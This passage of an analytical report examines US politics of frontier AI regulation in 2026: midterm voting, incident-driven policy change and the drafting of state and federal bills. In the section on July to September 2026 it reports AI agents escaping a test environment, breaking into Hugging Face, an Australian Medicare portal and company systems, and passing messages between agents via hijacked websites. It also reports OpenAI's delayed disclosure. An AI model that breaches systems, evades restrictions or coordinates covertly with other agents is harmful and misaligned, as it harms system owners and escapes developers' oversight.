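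The wording matters because the 56% would include both voters who object to a noisy building and voters who fear losing control of AI. The first group is probably larger. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 28% of respondents gave environmental damage as a reason to oppose a local data centre, 15% gave their quality of life and 10% gave higher bills, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, including one respondent who wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale deployment. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also tended to oppose local data centres, so the two worries are connected. But nobody has published an exit poll question about testing frontier models.

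An issue can also be a major factor for voters without changing their votes. Suppose 56 of every 100 voters call data centres a major factor, and 53 of those 56 would have chosen the same candidate anyway. If the other three switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the gap between the parties would move by six points, enough to decide many close races. The exit poll would show the same 56 percent if nobody had switched.

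### Politicians who changed their position

The clearest evidence that public concern affects politicians comes from before the vote. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, after opposition had grown, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, who was running for the Senate, also changed his position, as did several other Republican candidates, although Trump continued to support the industry.

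Abbott and Paxton both lost. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said his pause existed "in name only" and promised a moratorium. Politicians may learn that taking the public's side late won't prevent defeat, and either take that side earlier or decide that it isn't worth doing. Trump, who cannot run for president again, threatened days after the election to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad.

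Voters could also decide on data centres directly. Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict them in ten states, more than half in Ohio, and voters sided with the industry on only one. Other trackers' totals differ somewhat because some results came in late. These votes are better evidence of opinion than the congressional results because they didn't involve a party or candidate. But they took place where opposition was already strong enough to put a measure on the ballot, so they probably overstate opposition in the country as a whole.

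### Other reasons the Democrats won

Democrats did well almost everywhere in November, gaining nine Senate seats and winning at least 260 of the 435 House seats, according to *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke* (2026), a partisan commentary from Daily Kos. The president's party has lost House seats in nearly every midterm election since the Second World War, so Democrats could have expected gains even if AI had not come up in the campaign.

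Trump was an obvious cause of the Republicans' defeat. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that most voters in a survey covering all 50 states seemed exhausted and exasperated by him. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes Democratic voters as united against Trump but divided over which issues matter most. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked above data centres. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, but the surveys offer little support for that view.

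The results for the two networks' candidates also suggest that party mattered more than AI policy. The most prominent Leading the Future candidates to lose, Graham, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, were all Republicans. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary, won a hotly contested seat. Several Republicans backed by Public First, which takes the opposing side on AI regulation, also lost, while its Democrats did better. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI regulation, Public First's Republicans should have had an advantage.

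In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed a local data centre planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to planning to vote Democratic after adjusting for party, ideology and demographic differences. This makes it more plausible that the issue won Democrats some votes. But the survey questioned people only once, so some may have decided to vote Democratic first and then adopted the view that Democratic candidates were campaigning on.

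Sherrod Brown's victory in the Ohio Senate race is probably the best evidence of an effect. He and his supporters attacked the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, over tax breaks for data centre developers. Republican strategists had warned months earlier that the issue was an "anchor" around Husted's neck. Their warning is more persuasive than a campaign group claiming credit after the vote, because they had good reason to play down the issue in public. But Brown also led heavily among people who thought the economy was doing badly, according to CBS News (2026).

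### What the election changed for frontier safety

No measure on frontier safety was on the ballot, and few candidates campaigned mainly on it. Jon Ossoff of Georgia came closer than most in his victory speech, which attacked technology leaders for building bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. Annie Andrews, who defeated Graham, campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. A new member of Congress can fairly claim that voters want limits on AI companies, though voters did not choose between audits, licensing and a pause.

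The election weakened one argument against acting, that supporting AI regulation is politically dangerous. Before November, a cautious legislator could cite Bores as evidence for it, but Wiener, Rutinel and the many Democrats who attacked the industry and won are now evidence against it. According to the syndicated report in NDTV Profit, Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective said that members of Congress would fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they feared pro-AI spending. He has an interest in saying so, but the donors' retreat from contested races suggests that some of them had reached a similar view.

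Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, the number required to end debate on most bills. Democrats had 47 seats before the election, counting the independents who sit with them, so a gain of nine leaves them about four short. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would need about 11 Republican senators and 30 Republican representatives. Leading the Future can therefore stop a bill without a majority, and its allies in safe seats may be enough.

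A majority can hold hearings and demand documents from companies without Republican help. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has promised a great many subpoenas. Hearings and subpoenas could reveal facts about frontier models that developers would prefer to keep private. They would also keep the subject in the news, and Culpepper expects business to have the least influence when an issue gets that attention.

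His argument gives less reason to hope that public concern will affect the wording of a law, because few voters follow it. Trahan may have felt freer to rewrite Section 9(b) after the election, but hardly anyone will have voted with that clause in mind.

Leading the Future plans to keep spending in 2028, and Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favours regulation, says it will oppose candidates the industry supports. Primaries in which candidates of the same party disagree about testing or blocking frontier models would be the most informative races, because a national swing towards one party could not decide them.

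## The case that incidents and expert warnings come first

On a fourth view, companies, governments and voters all do little about a dangerous technology until something visibly goes wrong or an insider raises the alarm. Some of the earlier history fits this view. Petitions against hydrogen bombs followed the Bikini test, and DuPont gave up CFCs soon after new findings on the ozone layer. But most accidents don't lead to a law, so people who hold this view have to explain why some do.

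### From an accident to a law

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government. He described three "streams" that run mostly independently. In the first, officials come to see some condition as a problem because of statistics, complaints or a sudden event. In the second, specialists work on policies, often for years before anyone else is interested. In the third, politics changes because of events such as an election or a shift in the public mood.

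A major change becomes likely when a recognised problem, a ready policy and a favourable political mood coincide. Kingdon called this a policy window. Windows soon close, so advocates need to have a proposal ready. Kingdon also thought that a crisis rarely gets a subject onto the agenda by itself. It does so more easily if it confirms an existing worry or if similar events follow.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared US politics after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, harms a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He found that organised experts made a large difference. After an earthquake, engineers and seismologists could tell Congress how to reduce the damage next time.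 After a hurricane, Congress had no comparable group to advise it and mostly discussed relief for the victims.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee took on monopolies in steel, cars and banking before trying to lower drug prices (Wilkening, 2021). His 1961 bill would have required companies to license their patented drugs to competitors after three years and to prove that new drugs worked. It did not find enough support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy.

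Thalidomide, a sedative that many women in Europe took for morning sickness, had by then caused thousands of babies to be born with malformed limbs. It never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence that it was safe. But the company had already given more than 2.5 million tablets for trials to over 1,200 American doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients.

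Kefauver used the story to revive his bill. He alerted the press in July 1962, and the Washington Post published a profile of Kelsey. That article and the recall of the drug triggered changes Congress had been debating for years, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *keeping watch*. President Kennedy signed the law on 10 October, less than three months later.

The law that passed was no longer the one Kefauver had set out to pass. Congress had removed most of the provisions on price competition and kept the ones on safety and effectiveness, because thalidomide's harm to babies gave no reason to lower drug prices. The rule that drugs must work would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The new controls on clinical trials were much more relevant to the disaster.

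Some critics think Congress legislated too fast. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the law an example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and says it entrenched animal testing, although thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice. This is a fair warning about safety tests that reassure people without detecting the danger, but it is less fair to the requirement for proof of effectiveness, which Kefauver had proposed before the panic began.

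### July to September 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal security test had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes other bills proposed by members of both parties.

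Anthropic announced later in July that its own models had hacked into three companies' systems during security tests, and on 9 September it disclosed a fourth case. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks without disclosing it.

People inside the companies also spoke up. Employees signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, said Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than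 10%, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. The reaction in Congress was broader than it had been to earlier statements by OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and included some members who seldom pushed hard on AI, according to CNA's article of the same title. Amodei published his essay on slowing down four days after Coxon resigned.

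On 16 September Bernie Sanders held a private briefing for senators. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Nobody from a leading developer was due to speak. According to NDTV Profit (2026), Hinton called the attack a "little Chernobyl" and, when asked how long lawmakers had to act, said "maybe a year, but not much more". On the same day the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards (ARI, 2026).

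These responses did not all cite the same event:

| Date | Response | What it cited | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Two House members announced the Stop Rogue AI Act | Hugging Face | WLRN |
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley demanded answers from OpenAI | Hugging Face | CNA |
| 9 September | OpenAI backed California bills it had not endorsed before | A "recent jump in capabilities" | The Standard |
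| By 10 September | Many Democrats and some Republicans called for new rules | Coxon's concerns | CNA |
| By 10 September | Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive | Agents' wider attempts to evade safeguards | CNA |
| 16 September | Sanders's briefing | "The recent incident" | Stan |
| 16 September | Letter from advocacy groups | The summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts | ARI |

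Politicians can cite an event as the reason for something they already planned to do. John Thune, then the Senate majority leader, was negotiating an AI safety bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that people familiar with the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. But Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", so the resignation can't have started the work, though it may well have made the negotiators hurry.

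California is an even clearer case of one event following another without being caused by it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent checks of AI systems the day after Coxon quit, but the legislature had already passed both.

The Kill Switch Act probably owed its timing to the Hugging Face attack, but its text fits the attack poorly. The Act covers only systems that a developer offers to others, and only incidents outside "structured testing", whereas the attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. The idea of a shutdown requirement also predated the attack, as California's SB 1047 had included one in 2024. As with the 1962 drug law, a shocking event helped an existing proposal that would not have prevented the event.

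### Did stronger models cause both?

Rising capabilities could explain both the incidents and the responses. A model that is better at finding security flaws is more likely to break into something, and it may alarm officials even if it doesn't. Trump's June order on testing supports this explanation, because it came after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview but before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's stated reason for backing the California bills also supports it.

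The delays in disclosure help separate the two explanations. OpenAI's agents hijacked the German website in the spring and broke into an Australian government portal in June. The models were just as capable then, but governments did not react to either incident until they heard about it. AI also did not become much more capable between 7 and 10 September, when many members of Congress began calling for rules. Capabilities probably explain why governments worried more in 2026 than in 2023, while disclosures and warnings explain why they reacted when they did.

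Warnings without incidents had achieved less. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", and no federal safety law followed. By 2026 the models were stronger and real break-ins had also occurred, so we can't tell from comparing the two years which change made Congress listen.

### Attention fades

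The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public alarm about a problem usually gives way to boredom once people see what solving it would cost. Congress seemed to confirm this within three weeks. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for acting before the midterms was "essentially shut" on 16 September, and in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate negotiations had stalled by 29 September.

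Kingdon's account suggests that fading interest was only part of the trouble. Kefauver had a bill ready when the thalidomide story broke, but in mid-September 2026 the Senate negotiators had not published a text. They were considering a duty on developers to take "reasonable" steps to prevent harm, but nobody had said publicly what would count as reasonable. They were also still discussing how a company could challenge a ban on its model in court, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The problem had been recognised and the public mood had shifted before there was an agreed policy. The House had only four working days left before the election campaign, and even an agreed bill would probably have been vetoed.

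Congress also kept paying attention. On 30 September Hawley held a hearing at which he proposed making technology companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). In early December, compulsory incident reporting and continuous independent evaluation were among the leading proposals in Congress, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If each incident holds Congress's attention for two months and a bill takes a year, one incident will not be enough, but a new one every two months might be.

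New events can also draw attention away from AI safety. In November a spying scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive strengthened the push for chip export controls, which have little to do with whether American developers can control their models. A permanent AI committee would make work on AI safety depend less on the news. However, Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel to protect their own powers.

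### Companies often know first

Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires that the public and policymakers learn of it at the same time. This helps people who want change, because the industry has no time to prepare its own account. But a company can know about an AI incident for months before the public and policymakers do.

Emails and messages tabled in Australia's parliament show how this happened with the Medicare portal. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending hacked into the portal on 19 June and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed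 the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

The delay was 97 days. OpenAI apparently had not identified the incident for the first 54 days. It then waited 29 days before writing to Australia, and the last 14 days passed after the email arrived. Australian agencies had not noticed the intrusion, so they might never have learned of it without OpenAI's review.

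Companies don't fully control which incidents become public, though. According to Stan, six research groups found that OpenAI's agents had passed messages on at least ten other websites. The groups could discover this because the agents had left traces where outsiders could look. Public incidents also led to the discovery of another one: OpenAI began the review that uncovered the Medicare breach after the Hugging Face incident made headlines, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Outsiders are much less likely to find an incident that stays on a company's own computers, so the public depends on the company, or an employee who is willing to talk, to learn about it.

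### Why believe the experts?

People can dismiss a warning as self-interested or wrong. Suspicion of self-interest is strongest when a chief executive asks for rules that might hold back competitors, and weaker when an employee gives something up. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

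An expert's sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, but the expert can still be wrong. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, but hospitals still needed radiologists a decade later. His estimate of "maybe a year" therefore deserves some caution. Hubinger's 10% is also a personal judgment that nobody can check against past cases.

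Incidents provide some of the evidence that expert warnings lack. Safety researchers had long said that an agent might get round restrictions to complete its task, and the Medicare agent did this when the portal refused its requests. But an intrusion that Australian ministers called relatively minor is very weak evidence about the risk of human extinction. Legislators who reject the most alarming estimate and put the risk at 1% instead of 10% could still reasonably want independent audits.

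Kelsey's position in 1960 was much easier than Coxon's. Thalidomide's manufacturer needed Kelsey's approval and had not shown that the drug was safe, so she did not have to prove it was dangerous or persuade Congress of anything. If frontier developers needed similar approval, a sceptical expert inside government could delay a release without first winning a public argument.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

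An incident-reporting law would give companies less choice over disclosure. The Kill Switch Act would require reports within 15 days. Had a 15-day limit run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Only closer monitoring of its agents could have shortened the 54 days before 12 August.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts events in which AI caused or nearly caused real harm, while recent laws tend to use narrower categories, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). California's SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified on that ground. The Kill Switch Act might not have covered it either, because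 the agent was internal. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested a set of reporting criteria on ten documented incidents and identified four design patterns that cause current frameworks to miss incidents systematically.

Compulsory reports would also let researchers tell whether AI is becoming more dangerous. If companies disclosed 10% of 20 incidents one year and 60% of 10 incidents the next, the public would see the number rise from two to six although the real number had halved. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about existing databases. Self-driving cars are an exception because their makers must report incidents, so researchers can calculate an incident rate for the distance driven.

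Companies can report an incident to officials without the public learning of it. California keeps individual reports under SB 53 confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries. Confidentiality protects security details and may make companies more candid, but a confidential report won't alarm voters or put pressure on Congress.

Whistleblower protection would help when a company does not report. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also cover reports of security vulnerabilities and of a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect current and former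 employees and contractors from retaliation. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

SB 53 already protects some whistleblowers in California, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer on another team who discovered a hidden incident might not qualify. Grassley's bill would cover her, and would probably help her more than it would help someone like Coxon, whose warning was mostly about what AI might do in the future.

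## Who moved the main US bills on frontier AI safety

Drafts, amendments and votes are public, so a bill's history is harder to embellish than a company's account of its own intentions. It can show who wrote, pushed for and opposed the bill, how the text changed and who made the final decision. The changes often reveal the most, because someone cared enough to ask for each one.

### California's two attempts

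Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three campaign groups helped to develop and promote it as its sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, and several other California Democrats in Congress.

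In August 2024, after Anthropic had asked for amendments, legislators weakened the bill by dropping a proposed new state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm occurred. They then passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. This objection supports a broader law, whereas the companies wanted a narrower one or none, so either they had not persuaded him or his message left out some of his reasons.

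Newsom then sought advice from a group of academics that included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, along those lines. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors backed SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it in September. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

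| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that earn over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No prohibition |
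| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down completely | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first serious violation, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 left out the duties in SB 1047 that could have kept a model off the market, and its maximum fines are much lower. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, the maximum fine for a first serious violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

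Too much changed between SB 1047 and SB 53 to tell what persuaded Newsom to sign the second. SB 53 was milder, academics whom Newsom had chosen supported its approach, and Anthropic, a leading developer, endorsed it without reservations. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 despite Anthropic's more qualified support. He might have signed SB 53 without Anthropic's endorsement, since his own advisers had recommended most of its contents.

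### New York, Illinois and California's laws on auditors

Alex Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act with the state senator Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The agreed changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

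Bores had himself dropped a section on outside audits. He and Gounardes thought it had become too weak, and legislators in other states warned him that it might become a ceiling for later audit laws, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*. They decided to save audits for a separate bill. Other legislators influenced the text here, although the only evidence is Bores's own account.

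Illinois passed its frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the Great American AI Act appeared in June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Illinois bill gave developers a third state law to follow and supporters of a single federal rule another reason to hurry. When Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

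California returned to independent checks in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the attorney general to approve private bodies that would certify AI models. An early version gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, much as Ball's proposal for private governance did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, as first drafted, required AI auditors to register with the state.

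Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification, was SB 813's main outside advocate. In July 2026 its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praised the FRONTIER Act for including a similar idea. Fathom fits Kingdon's description of specialists who keep a proposal ready until politicians want one. SB 813 had been before the legislature for well over a year when the summer's incidents made independent checks more popular.

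### The fight over preemption

While states were writing these laws, Republicans in Congress and the White House tried to override them. The House passed a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill in May 2025, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed it in the Senate. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with him and then abandoned it. She forced the vote that removed the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Senate voted 99–1 for removal, but not all 99 senators opposed preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he had clearly lost.

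In November 2025 Trump called on Republicans to try again to block state AI laws, through either the annual defence bill or a separate one. Public Citizen replied that an alliance of both parties, social conservatives, parents' groups, medical professionals and child safety campaigners had already rejected the idea, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that the attempt through the defence bill also failed.

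On 11 December Trump instead issued Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast, he used it to direct a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws and to cut states off from some federal broadband money if their AI rules were "onerous". Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, argued that an executive order could not block states, and Steve Bannon called it "entirely unenforceable" in a post he later deleted. Newsom, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights also opposed it, according to Lau and colleagues. Separately, attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to efforts by the Federal Communications Commission to preempt state AI laws. Only two of them were Republicans, so opposition among attorneys general was less bipartisan than the Senate vote might suggest.

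States kept legislating despite the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following spring. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the trade group CCIA asked him to veto it.

Pressure from the White House worked better on a Republican legislature. Utah's HB 286 came from Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. The White House sent its letter of 12 February to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, where the bill then died. This sequence suggests that the letter mattered, although some senators may have had their own doubts about the bill.

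Despite defying the administration, Fiefia unseated a sitting Republican senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, Broadband Breakfast reports. Voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI, but other Republican legislators will have noticed that the White House's opposition didn't end his career.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's draft of 4 June 2026 would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and admit licensed auditors every six months. Violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build models, though states could still regulate how people use them. Two more members from each party backed the draft.

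Critics of the draft mostly objected to its preemption clause. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed the clause, while two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Ted Lieu and the other chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), whose president, Brad Carson, also co-founded Public First, ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption would make it worse than no law. On 16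 June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

The sponsors then split up the package, which as a single bill could have gone to eight House committees. They introduced the safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer:

- Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
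- Developers that also earn more than $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- Developers that earn more than $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion would also have to retain an independent verification organisation to assess their risks continuously.

Counting a company's spending partly solves the problem of rich start-ups with little revenue. A company with $2 billion in spending and $60 million in revenue would have avoided the June draft's main duties, but the July bill would put it in the middle tier.

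The bill would also give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one would last 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Developers could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, so it would be harder for the government to issue another unexplained order like the one that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June.

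The standard for ordinary oversight is less strict than the emergency power might suggest. The verification organisations would assess whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $100 billion, could meet that standard if its expected benefits were $200 billion. Someone who thinks no company should impose a 1% chance of catastrophe on everyone else would want a fixed limit on the risk, whatever the benefits.

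Campaign groups can claim some credit for the narrower preemption clause. Section 9(b) covers only catastrophic risk and leaves in place state laws on matters such as protecting minors. After this change, Public Knowledge dropped its opposition and backed the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The clause could still greatly affect state law. The sponsors' summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets, even though the clause's ban on "new" obligations seems to spare existing laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that if a court struck down the federal transparency duties, the clause would still block state ones, because the bill doesn't make the clause depend on those duties.

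*Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from Trahan's office, quotes praise from safety groups, researchers and think tanks but nothing from a frontier developer. Her staff chose the quotations, so the release is a poor guide to overall opinion. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) is less favorable.

The Hugging Face attack also helped the sponsors make their case. A statement that Trahan's office released with the bill mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. But most of the bill's ideas were already in the June draft, and many came from state legislators, whose laws the bill would override. Hendrix notes that the draft appeared to borrow from the California, New York and Illinois laws. Its definition of a catastrophic risk, for example, uses the same thresholds for casualties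 and property damage as SB 53.

### The Senate draft and Sanders's ban

The Senate negotiators, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, discussed stronger powers than the June draft had emphasised. Their draft would have placed a duty on developers to prevent harm and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The commerce secretary could also have sent government auditors to test a company's products, Reuters reported. The draft would have overridden state laws on some of the same risks, so even the negotiators who wanted a federal power to block models accepted preemption as part of the bill.

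Stan reports that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz controlled the timetable as chair of the Commerce Committee. Before the August recess, he had cancelled a session to consider AI legislation, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In late September he told Everett and Gold that he was "frustrated" by the lack of agreement and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election. Trump had said that existing powers were adequate.

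Bernie Sanders began with the strongest measure, a ban, and has not yet had to bargain over it. He announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, and presented it with Greg Casar on 23 September. The bill would pause advanced AI development, then require companies to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could force a company to dissolve.

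The Sanders bill had support from some employees of the companies it would restrict, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). According to MeriTalk, the bill's summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A developer and a regulator could disagree about whether a model already on sale meets that definition. The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, but it may make audits and emergency orders look moderate by comparison.

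### After the elections

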